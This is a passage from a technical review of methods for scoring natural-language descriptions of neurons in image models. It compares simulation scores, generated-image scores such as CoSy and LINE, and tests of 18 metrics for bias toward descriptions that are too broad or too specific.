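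Some studies of language models instead report accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses this measure for sparse autoencoder features. Accuracy has the opposite problem when activations are rare. On the larger set in the table, a judge that always answers no is right 99% of the time.

Yes-or-no scoring also discards the strength of the neuron's response. For the neuron in the worked example, "snow or dog" would get a perfect score, even though it omits that snow matters more.

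### Whether the simulator can see the concept

All these scores depend on the simulator's ability to recognise the concept in images. If it can't, a correct description will score badly. In the worked example, suppose SigLIP could not recognise dogs and gave every image a probability of 0.02 for "dog". The score for "3 × snow + 2 × dog" would fall from 0.99 to 0.79, the same as for "snow" alone.

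The supplement to the final crowd study shows how often this might happen. The researchers measured how well a SigLIP model detected the concept matched to each of 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50. They used AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| AUC of SigLIP on the matched concept | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
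| Below 0.6 | 217 | 11% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 10% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 10% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 18% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 52% |

SigLIP's detection was nearly perfect for about half the neurons, but for 217 it was at best barely better than chance. Some of those failures may be due to the wording of the label rather than the image. Oikarinen and Weng mention that the labels in their own experiments include "leporid", a category that contains rabbits, and a simulator may not be able to interpret that name alone. If so, the label is also a poor one for most human readers.

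Even with an AUC of 0.99, predictions can be poor when the concept is rare. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.99 means that an image showing it ranks on average below 1% of the others, or about 500 images. SigLIP predicts the unit badly if all 50 rank below 500 lookalikes, but very well if 49 rank at the very top and the last ranks in the middle. The 1,059 neurons could include both cases.

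Some simulators use captions instead of the image itself. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cut each image into a grid of patches and use a captioning model to describe every patch. A language model takes the captions for five strongly activating and five random images, along with the feature's description, and predicts the activation for each patch. This brings the vision procedure closer to the original one for text, and it lets the score depend on where in the image a feature responds, which whole-image SigLIP scoring can't do. But the language model only has access to what the captions mention. A feature that responds to a faint texture will get a poor score if the caption is just "a sofa", even if the feature's description is accurate.

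### What a low score means

Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons for their low scores: the neurons have no simple description, the descriptions are not good enough, or the simulator is not good enough. They believe the first accounts for a large part of the problem, but the scores alone can't show how much each contributes.

Labelled images make it possible to estimate how much the simulator's mistakes lower the score. Like rater errors, these mistakes multiply the true correlation by a factor, provided they are unrelated to the unit's activation both among images that show the concept and among those that don't. This factor, r_simulator, is the correlation between the simulator's output and the concept's actual presence. If r_simulator is 0.4, a score of 0.3 suggests a true correlation of 0.75, which would make the description a good one. If r_simulator is 0.95, the same score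 suggests a true correlation of 0.32. Where no labels exist, as with most free-text descriptions, a few hundred human judgments could give a rough estimate of r_simulator.

The assumption fails if the simulator and the unit make the same mistakes. A unit meant to detect huskies may also activate on wolves, and if SigLIP also mistakes the wolves for huskies, the label "husky" will score too high. A weak simulator can therefore make scores too high or too low, though scores for rare concepts it can't detect at all will usually be too low.

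Lee and colleagues' results on language models show that simulation scores and human ratings can differ widely. They used GPT-4 to write new descriptions for neurons whose original descriptions had scored above 0.35, and a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new descriptions scored about 0.22 on average. Five of the researchers rated descriptions of neurons chosen in the same way at about 4.3 out of 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. The weaker simulator may explain part of the low average, and so may the selection, because neurons chosen for a high score tend to score lower on a second test. The ratings could also be too generous.

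Some evidence suggests that better simulators will narrow the gap. Oikarinen and Weng repeated their evaluation of ResNet-50 with an older CLIP model as the simulator.

| Method | CLIP as simulator | SigLIP as simulator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.100 | 0.124 | 24% |
| MILAN | 0.079 | 0.092 | 17% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.173 | 0.187 | 8% |
| Linear explanations, dataset labels | 0.255 | 0.292 | 15% |
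| Linear explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.296 | 0.377 | 27% |

Every method scored higher with the stronger simulator, and the order of the methods stayed the same. But the descriptions that another SigLIP model had helped to write improved most, and those from CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP, improved least. Some of the improvement is probably due to the similarity between explainer and simulator, and Oikarinen and Weng say that a related simulator boosts their own method's score.

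The final crowd study found a smaller gain from a newer model. Combining human ratings with estimates from SigLIP 2 instead of SigLIP reduced the error in the resulting correlations from 19.7% to about 18%. In a separate comparison on ten neurons with clear ImageNet concepts, where a simulator should do well, SigLIP with no human ratings was about as accurate as 800 human judgments per neuron. Neither result shows how much a better model would help with the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could hardly detect.

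Other causes of a low score will remain whichever model does the simulating. In the first block of layers of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version of linear explanations averages 0.23 instead of 0.38. Oikarinen and Weng attribute this partly to neurons that are harder to describe, and partly to the simulator, which gives one number for the whole image even though these neurons respond to particular places in it. A segmentation model, which labels each region of an image separately, could address the second problem but would take more computation.

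## Finding or generating images that fit a description

Human ratings and simulation scores start from images the researcher has already chosen. A researcher can instead start from the description, find or generate images that fit it, and measure how strongly the unit responds to them. If a unit is labeled "bus" but doesn't respond to pictures of buses, the label is wrong. This test can catch errors that top-image ratings may miss, but pictures of buses can't show whether the unit also responds to trams.

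A retrieval score uses existing images that fit the description, and a generation score uses newly synthesised ones. Retrieval requires a collection with enough fitting images and a dependable way to find them. Generation avoids both requirements, but it assumes that the generator produces images that match the description and that the network responds to them as it would to photographs.

### Retrieval from an existing collection

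Labels are the most dependable way to find images that fit a description. INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC, the probability that a random image with the label activates the unit more than a random image without it. AUC can also score a description from any other method, provided the dataset has annotations for that description.

Images are rarely annotated for free-text descriptions. A researcher could use CLIP or SigLIP to rank images by how well they match a description and keep the best matches, but would have to decide how many to keep. Suppose the correct description of a unit is "Alpine ibex on a cliff", which fits 5 of 50,000 photographs. If the researcher keeps the top 50, at least 45 of them show something else, so a unit that outputs 1 for ibexes on cliffs and 0 for everything else would average at most 0.1. An equally well-described "dog" unit would average close to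 1, because many more of the photographs show dogs.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) uses retrieval for a related purpose, to find which components of a vision transformer carry information about colour, pattern, shape or location. It maps each component's output into CLIP's embedding space and measures, for every image, how similar the output is to CLIP's embedding of a text, such as the name of a colour. It then measures how similar CLIP's own representation of each image is to the same text. If the two sets of similarities correlate strongly, the component would retrieve much the same images as CLIP. The study treats this correlation as the ground truth, and its own way of ranking components agreed well with it on every model. The design could be adapted to score neuron descriptions, but the scores would depend on what CLIP can recognise,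 just as simulation scores depend on the simulator.

### How CoSy generates and scores images

Kopf and colleagues used image generators because it is hard to collect natural images for every description a method might produce. Their evaluation, *CoSy*, has three steps.

1. A text-to-image model receives the description inside a fixed prompt and generates a set of images. By default the model is Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and there are 50 images per description.
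2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of its training dataset. The researcher records the unit's activation on each image, taking the mean over all locations if the unit is a channel.
3. Two formulas compare the activations on the synthetic images with those on the controls.

Let a₁ to aₙ be the activations on the n control images and b₁ to bₘ those on the m synthetic images. The first formula is the AUC that INVERT uses, with synthetic images in place of labelled ones:

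$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i<b_j]$$

The term 1[aᵢ < bⱼ] is 1 if the synthetic image activates the unit more than the control and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 1, and a description unrelated to the unit should get about 0.5. The second formula is the mean activation difference,

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a}$$

where the bars denote means and s_a is the standard deviation of the control activations. A MAD of 3 means that the synthetic images activate the unit, on average, three control standard deviations more than the photographs do.

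A hypothetical neuron responds to all buses but most strongly to school buses. Its activations on five control photographs are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The generator makes four images for each of three labels.

| Label | Activations on synthetic images | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| school bus | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 3.50 |
| bus | 1.5, 3.5, 4, 5 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 2.50 |
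| vehicle | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

Both measures penalise "vehicle", which a rating based on top images might not. But both also score "school bus" higher than the correct label. This is an example of the bias towards over-specific descriptions that Oikarinen and colleagues show for scores of this kind.

AUC and MAD can also diverge. AUC can't rise above 1, so it can't distinguish between two labels whose images all activate the neuron more strongly than every control image. MAD can, but a single image can change it a lot. If the last "vehicle" image had activated the neuron at 45 instead of 4.5, the MAD for "vehicle" would have risen to 10.9, while its AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

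Generating images is slow compared with simulation. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three graphics processors to generate 50 images for each of three descriptions. At that rate, generating images for one description of each of the 2,048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 would take more than five days.

### CoSy's own sanity checks

Kopf and colleagues first checked how closely the synthetic images resemble photographs of the same thing. They chose 50 ImageNet classes at random, tried five prompts with two generators, and measured similarity between CLIP embeddings. With SDXL, a close-up prompt gave the highest average similarity, 0.72, compared with 0.64 for "a painting of [concept]". The prompt "photo of [concept]" worked best for the scene dataset Places365, so they used it for networks trained on scenes.

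Next they checked whether networks respond differently to synthetic images and photographs. They took 50 output neurons, each representing one ImageNet class, from each of four classifiers. The synthetic images activated these neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the difference was small compared with its spread.

In the most important check, the researchers scored two descriptions of each output neuron: its true class name and a randomly chosen class name. True names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on all four networks, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for true names and close to 0 for random ones. Removing photographs of the true class from the control set made little difference. The scores also varied little with the generator's random seed. Over ten seeds and six classes, the AUC averaged 0.998 with a standard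 deviation of 0.0007.

These checks show that the procedure works in an easy case, where the description names a common object and the alternative is badly wrong. A random class name for the "coffee mug" neuron will usually be something like "submarine", while description methods are more likely to disagree over "mug", "cup" and "crockery". Output neurons are also unusual because training assigned each of them one class.

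### The 2024 benchmark of methods and layers

*CoSy* then compared three description methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The average AUCs were as follows.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
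| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN came last every time. Of the other two, INVERT had the higher AUC on four networks, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD on five. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC. Some differences are also too small to interpret. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the gap of 0.01 is less than one standard error for samples of 50 neurons.

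MILAN's scores are harder to interpret. MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw. A low score for "white areas" could mean that the neuron doesn't respond to white areas or that the generator failed to produce any. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable to people, so if it is too abstract to draw, the low score partly reflects a flaw in the description. This is fair for "similar patterns" but less so for "white areas", which a person could easily check against photographs.

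The ResNet18 comparison covered neurons from five depths and added FALCON, a method that uses CLIP to match captions to cropped images. Scores were generally higher in later layers, and this trend was clearer for MAD than for AUC. FALCON and MILAN often had AUCs near 0.5. FALCON's original settings accept only 27 neurons in this network, so its filters were switched off to get a random sample. A separate comparison on those 27 neurons also put FALCON and MILAN below the other two methods. The lower scores in early layers could come from worse descriptions or from the image generator, since early neurons tend to respond to colours and textures that are difficult to prompt for.

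### MAIA's two sets of generated images

Shaham and colleagues also used generated images to evaluate MAIA, their agent that generates and edits images while it investigates a neuron. They compared the unit's average activation on images that should activate it if the description is right with its average activation on images that should not. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore class this evaluation as a close variant of MAD. Shaham and colleagues separately tested MAIA on artificial neurons.

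If both sets are generated, a unit that responds to the glossy look of synthetic pictures will respond to both, and the effect will largely cancel. In *CoSy*, which uses photographs as controls, the same unit would score well with almost any description.

The second set can catch overly narrow labels if it includes images that nearly fit the description. If the bus neuron is labeled "school bus", neither a picture of a teapot nor one of a red city bus should activate it. The teapot won't, but the city bus will, which shows that the label is too narrow. Unrelated images like the teapot only repeat what ordinary controls already test.

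### LINE and the overlap between method and score

Some methods now write descriptions by the same process that generation scores use to judge them. The clearest example is *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), which runs a loop between a language model and an image generator. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. SDXL generates five images of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the best concepts in one phrase, LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

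For neuron 1255 of a ResNet50 trained on Places365, the highest-scoring initial descriptions were "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round, the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the highest-scoring description. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

LINE's search score is almost the same as MAD. For a given neuron, the mean and standard deviation of the control activations don't depend on the description, so ranking descriptions by MAD is the same as ranking them by average activation on synthetic images, which LINE maximises directly. LINE differs only in using fewer pictures and varying the camera angle and lighting in its prompts.

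LINE's strong results on *CoSy* are therefore unsurprising. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognise the problem and also report a SigLIP simulation score, which uses no generated images. They tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. The averages below cover only the four ResNets, because a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's cropping code affected its results on the two transformers.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Simulation correlation |
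|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.058 |

The correlations are far below those that Oikarinen and Weng measured, so they are only useful for comparisons within this study. LINE leads clearly on both generation scores. On simulation it is level with Describe-and-Dissect, which has the lowest AUC of the four. If the two transformers are included, LINE also comes first on simulation, with 0.047 against 0.041. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that fixing the bug would close the overall gap. Describe-and-Dissect also uses generated images to choose among its candidates, so generating images while writing descriptions does not guarantee a high generation score. LINE goes further by repeatedly searching for text that raises the score.

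Zaigrajew and colleagues also gave the baselines CLIP-Dissect and INVERT smaller vocabularies than in the original benchmark, leaving out the dataset class names that Kopf and colleagues had added. CLIP-Dissect's AUC on the ImageNet ResNet50 was 0.95 in the original benchmark and 0.87 in the later test, though the two also used different neurons.

Variants of LINE help to show what the search adds. These averages cover all six networks.

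| Variant | AUC | MAD | Simulation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best initial class name, no search | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Standard LINE, using SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE using FLUX, another generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Top three concepts joined by "and" | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |

Searching with FLUX while still scoring with SDXL lowers LINE's AUC by only 0.02 and leaves it well ahead of the other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that using the same generator for search and scoring matters only when the evaluation uses generated images. Their test rules out that LINE wins mainly by exploiting quirks of SDXL. A larger overlap between search and scoring remains, because both versions of LINE search for text whose generated images excite the neuron.

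The rest of the table suggests how much that overlap matters. The search raises MAD by 23% over the best initial class name but raises the simulation score by only about 4%, and on three of the six networks the class name has the higher simulation score. Joining three concepts raises AUC by only 0.01 but raises the simulation score by about 50%. The extra concepts probably cover images that a single concept misses, which a generation score doesn't measure. A high *CoSy* score for LINE is therefore good evidence that pictures of the concept activate the neuron, but weak evidence that the concept accounts for most of what activates it, or that LINE describes neurons better than a method that never optimised for the score.

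### Synthetic images and photographs

A more basic objection is that networks may respond differently to synthetic images than to real ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) reports evidence of this from three recent generators. It uses Visual-TCAV to measure how important a concept is to a classifier's decision, and compares the results for real and generated pictures of the concept. The importance changed by an average of about 0.04, with a standard deviation larger than the average. The paper concludes that the generated pictures don't reproduce the explanatory behaviour of real ones, even though they look similar.

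That experiment measured how important concepts are to classes, not how neurons activate, so it is only indirect evidence about generation scores. *CoSy* provides more direct evidence. Random class names scored slightly under 0.5, so output neurons did not respond to pictures merely because they were synthetic. A hidden neuron that detects blurred backgrounds or studio lighting could respond to synthetic pictures regardless of their subject, and a researcher can test for this by scoring a few unrelated descriptions on the same neuron. If "teapot" and "submarine" score 0.9 as well as "bus", the score for "bus" is little evidence that the neuron detects buses.

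### Pictures that miss the meaning of the text

A generator can also produce images that don't match the description. One of LINE's proposals for the weightlifting neuron was "weighted axis", a reasonable phrase for the shape of a barbell, but it scored 0.16. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite it as a concept that SDXL fails to generate. They note that such failures are easy to spot because LINE keeps its images, but a person still has to check them.

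Ambiguous words cause a less obvious problem. For neuron 1408 in ResNet50, LINE returned "organ", and pictures generated from that word activated the neuron at 3.55, well above the 99th percentile for photographs. When *CoSy* evaluated the same word, it got an AUC of 0.52, no better than chance, while "gong" got 0.97. A likely explanation is that LINE's prompt produced the musical instrument and *CoSy*'s, which asks for a close-up, produced a body part.

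Even accurate pictures may show only a narrow range of what the text covers. With the close-up prompt, SDXL's pictures of a class had an average CLIP similarity of 0.89 to one another, compared with 0.72 to real photographs of the class. Kopf and colleagues also compared pictures for "pug" and "ladybug" with pictures for increasingly broad terms, up to "entity", and found that the broader terms did not give more varied pictures. If the generator draws mostly golden retrievers for "dog", a neuron that responds only to golden retrievers will get a high score for the label "dog". Generation scores are usually good for detecting labels that are too broad, but not in this case. Photographs retrieved from a varied collection would work better, as would prompts that name different breeds.

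### Other things in the picture

A picture of one thing usually contains others. An image generator prompted with "camel" may well add a desert, so a neuron that responds to sand could score highly with the label "camel". The mistake can be detected only if the control photographs include enough deserts without camels, and few control sets do.

Results from Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, suggest that this happens in practice. They described sparse autoencoder features in two vision encoders and scored the descriptions with pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, using random photographs as controls. They gave the model that wrote the descriptions either only the regions of the top images where the feature was active, or the whole images with those regions highlighted. When given the whole images, the model often named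 an animal even though the feature responded to the background. For example, it wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" for a feature that seems to respond to dense branches.

They counted these mistakes in 300 features, chosen because two description methods scored very differently on them. For the encoder of the model InternVL3, they found 19 when the describer saw only the active regions and 125 when it saw whole images. Yet the average AUC over the features they evaluated was slightly higher for whole images, at 0.775 against 0.768. A picture of a bird on a blossoming branch also contains the branch, so the feature responds and the description gets credit. IoU, computed here between the feature's active region and the region that a segmentation model finds for the description, was lower for whole images, at 0.201 against 0.224. These results are what one would expect if such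 pictures raised the AUC, but they don't prove it, because the whole-image descriptions may have been better in other respects and the 300 features were not typical.

Image editing tests a label more directly. Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate a neuron and had an editing model remove only the object named in its label. Removing a volcano from one neuron's images and a steam train from another's brought activations close to zero. The activations should have stayed high if the neurons were responding to the surrounding landscape. The editing model sometimes left the object in place, changed other parts of the picture or returned an image at a different resolution, so the researchers had to inspect the results by hand.

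## Why two scores can disagree about the same description

Two scores may differ because a rater, simulator or image generator made a mistake, but they can also differ when every entry in the concept vector is right. Recall doesn't fall when a description is too broad, and precision doesn't fall when it is too narrow. Many other measures have one of these weaknesses in a less obvious form. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for these weaknesses and applied them to 18 measures.

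### Deleting and adding labels

Both tests start from a unit and the concept vector of its correct description, which has a 1 for each image that shows the concept and a 0 for every other image. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. If m of n images show the concept, the extra-labels test changes each 0 to 1 with probability m / (n − m), which doubles the number of ones on average. This imitates a description that is too general, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

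A sound measure should give both altered vectors a lower score than the original. For unit k, with activation vector a, original concept vector c and altered vector c′, the change is

$$\Delta s(k)=s(a,c')-s(a,c)$$

The researchers first rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1. This halves any change in correlation, which normally runs from −1 to 1. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

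They used eight groups of real units. Four came from image classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places365, two from models of bird photographs, and two from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Most were output units or units trained to detect a named concept, so their correct descriptions were known. Hidden neurons have no such description, so the researchers used the class or broader category with the highest IoU instead.

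They also simulated ideal units, which output 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is not. The simulated concepts ranged in frequency from about half of the inputs to 1 in 10,000, and a measure had to pass at every frequency.

### Results for 18 measures

Several of the measures need a definition.

- AUC is the probability that a random image that activates the unit has a higher concept entry than a random image that doesn't, with ties counted as half.
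- Inverse AUC is the measure that INVERT and *CoSy* call AUC, which compares activations on images with and without the concept.
- Balanced accuracy averages two shares: the activating images that show the concept, and the other images that don't. Its inverse groups the images by concept instead of by activation.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off on the concept entries varies. Its inverse varies the cut-off on the activations and swaps the roles of unit and concept.
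- Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the mean from each list.
- MAD here is the plain difference between the two mean activations, without the division by a standard deviation in *CoSy*.

The table gives the average share of real units whose score fell, grouped as the researchers classify the measures.

| Measure | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass both tests** | | |
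| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| **Miss descriptions that are too general** | | |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| **Miss descriptions that are too specific** | | |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
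| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| **Fail both tests** | | |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| **Borderline** | | |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |

A result near 50% means the score was about as likely to rise as to fall. Deleting half the labels at random leaves a random half of the concept's images, and their average activation may be slightly higher or lower than before. Precision and MAD depend mainly on that average. With the two models of bird photographs excluded, MAD fell for only about 48% of units when half the labels were deleted.

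The result for WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information), which MILAN uses to choose its descriptions, depends on its settings. Extra labels make a concept more common, and WPMI penalises common concepts only through λ. When the labels doubled, WPMI never fell in three of the eight groups, and in four others it fell for over 90% of units. Inverse AUPRC passes on average and fails the simulation only when about half of the inputs contain the concept.

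The paper applies the pass mark to averages over the eight groups, but Oikarinen and colleagues say on their project page that a measure must reach 90% in each group. By that stricter rule, only correlation and cosine similarity pass. F1, IoU and AUPRC fail on the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units and AUPRC for 84%.

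The cut-off for counting a unit as active may explain the failure of F1 and IoU. Suppose a concept appears in 100 images, and a strict cut-off counts the unit as active on only 5 of them. IoU is 5/100, or 0.05. If the test deletes 50 labels but happens to keep the labels on 3 of those 5 images, IoU rises to 3/52, or 0.058. If it keeps only 2, IoU falls to 2/53, or 0.038. Correlation avoids this problem because it uses all the activations.

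### One concept in 50 of 50,000 images

A perfect description of a rarely active unit shows the common cause of most of the failures. For example, a unit might output 1 on 50 of 50,000 images and 0 on the rest, and its description might fit exactly those 50. Doubling the number of labeled images adds 50 that don't activate the unit, while halving it removes 25 that do.

| Measure | Correct labels | Labels doubled | Labels halved |
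|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the images neither show the concept nor activate the unit. A description that fits no image would also get 0.999. AUC barely falls when the number of labels doubles because the 50 mistaken labels are a small fraction of the 49,950 images that don't activate the unit. Inverse AUC and MAD barely fall when the number of labels halves because the 25 activating images without a label are mixed in with 49,950 inactive ones.

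For an ideal unit active on a share γ of the images, the correlations after the two changes are

$$r_{\text{halved}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}},\qquad r_{\text{doubled}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-2\gamma}{2-2\gamma}}$$

Both approach 1/√2, or 0.71, as the concept becomes rarer. Accuracy instead falls by γ/2 and γ, so its drop shrinks toward zero. Many of the failing measures do well on common concepts. For example, each bird concept appears in at least 5% of the photographs, and inverse AUC fell for every unit tested on these concepts when half the labels were missing. In an ImageNet classifier, it fell for 21% of the output units.

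AUC does fall in the example, by 0.0005, and it fails the test only because the researchers ignore falls below 0.001. The choice of threshold matters for some measures. With a threshold of 0.0001, balanced accuracy would have passed both tests on the ImageNet output units. But Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a rare enough concept makes the fall smaller than any fixed threshold. The penalty for an overly general description would also be hard to detect in practice, because errors by real raters or simulators would obscure it. If a rater overlooks just one of the 50 activating images, AUC falls by 0.01, which is 20 times the penalty for doubling the labels.

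They also relate their results to the common view that AUPRC handles rare concepts better than AUC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject that view as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showing that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for subpopulations with more frequent positive labels. They are comparing classifiers, and their finding doesn't change the calculation here, in which AUPRC falls to about 0.5 whether the labels double or halve. But passing these tests doesn't make AUPRC the better measure for every purpose.

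### Ratings and generation scores err in opposite directions

A top-image rating measures recall, while *CoSy*'s two generation scores are inverse AUC and a version of MAD. For the rare concept above, a literal rater gives the description with doubled labels a perfect score and the one with halved labels about 0.5. If the generator draws each kind of image as often as it occurs in the data, inverse AUC gives the first description 0.75 and the second almost 1. The rating and inverse AUC therefore rank the descriptions in opposite orders, even though the raters answered correctly and the generated images matched the text.

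The direction of a disagreement can help identify the fault in a description. Suppose a unit labeled "bird" responds only to flying birds. All its top images show birds, so the rating is high, but generated pictures of perched birds don't activate it. If the generated pictures are good, a high rating with a low generation score suggests that the description is too general. Now suppose a unit labeled "fire engine" responds equally to dogs and fire engines. Every generated fire engine activates it, but about half of its top images show dogs. A low rating with a high generation score suggests that the description covers only part of what the unit responds to.

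A description can still be inaccurate when the two scores agree. In the earlier bus example, the top ten images were all school buses, so "school bus" would score highly on both checks even though the neuron responds to every bus.

Simulation scores can disagree with each other for the same reason. Correlation passes both tests when computed on a whole dataset, but becomes more like recall with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a sample of 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. If a description wrongly applies to 50 of 50,000 images, the 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. In their simulation at this frequency, the score fell in 2.7% of runs.

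They think this explains a result from language models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about the concept and no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. Descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations could therefore have fairly low F1-scores. Researchers can still oversample strongly activating inputs if they weight the results to correct for it, as Oikarinen and colleagues do in their crowd study.

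Two measures can rank the same sets of labels in opposite orders. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew and colleagues compare LINE's labels with Describe-and-Dissect's for a ResNet18 trained on Places365. LINE's labels had a higher average *CoSy* AUC (0.93 versus 0.85) but a lower correlation with SigLIP's predictions (0.051 versus 0.064).

Narrow labels could produce such a gap. For a unit that is either on or off, and rarely on, a label that fits a random fraction f of the activating images and no other images has a correlation of about √f. A label that fits only 1% of the activating images would therefore have a correlation of about 0.1, while its inverse AUC would stay close to 1. But SigLIP's mistakes also lower correlations, and real neurons vary in how strongly they respond, so these figures don't show that LINE's labels are too narrow.

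### Why generated images require a measure that fails

Replacing inverse AUC with correlation would not fix generation scores. The concept vector marks every control photograph as 0, even though some of them show the concept, so it is missing labels. A measure that is sensitive to missing labels, such as correlation, would give a correct description a lower score the more common its concept is among the controls.

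For example, an ideal unit for dogs and an ideal unit for Alpine ibex might each have the right description and be scored with 50 perfect generated images and 50,000 control photographs. Of the photographs, 5,000 show dogs and 50 show ibex.

| Correct description | IoU | Correlation | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Alpine ibex | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |

Correlation would make the dog description look almost worthless. Inverse AUC treats the two more fairly because photographs that show the concept but lack its label hardly affect the score. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore call its failure on the missing-labels test desirable when the images are generated. For the same reason, inverse AUC can't detect a description that is too specific, so they advise against relying on it alone.

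One remedy is to have another model, such as SigLIP, label every image, including the controls. The study can then use correlation, but the result depends on how well that model recognises the concept. Another remedy is to estimate precision from generated images and recall from existing ones, then combine the two into an F1-score, as Huang and colleagues do for language models. For the bus neuron, "vehicle" had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05, for an F1-score of 0.10. "School bus" had a recall of 0.30 over all the activating images and a precision of 1, for an F1-score of 0.46. If recall were estimated only from the top ten images, "school bus" would get a perfect F1-score, so the combination works only if the recall estimate also covers weaker activations.

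The researchers also combined other pairs of measures using the harmonic mean, the average that F1 uses. The combination of AUC and inverse AUC passed at every frequency in the simulation. In ResNet-50, this combined score fell for 89% of hidden neurons when half the labels were missing, slightly too few to pass. The researchers consider such combinations promising but want a more thorough study before anyone relies on them.

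### Whether random changes resemble real mistakes

A real description that is too general adds related images, not random ones. "Dog" in place of "husky" adds malamutes and terriers, some of which may activate the unit weakly. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet vision transformer with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For 1,000 class units, they replaced the class with the smallest category that contains it. For 400 units they built to represent broader categories, they replaced the category with its largest subclass. The table shows some of the results.

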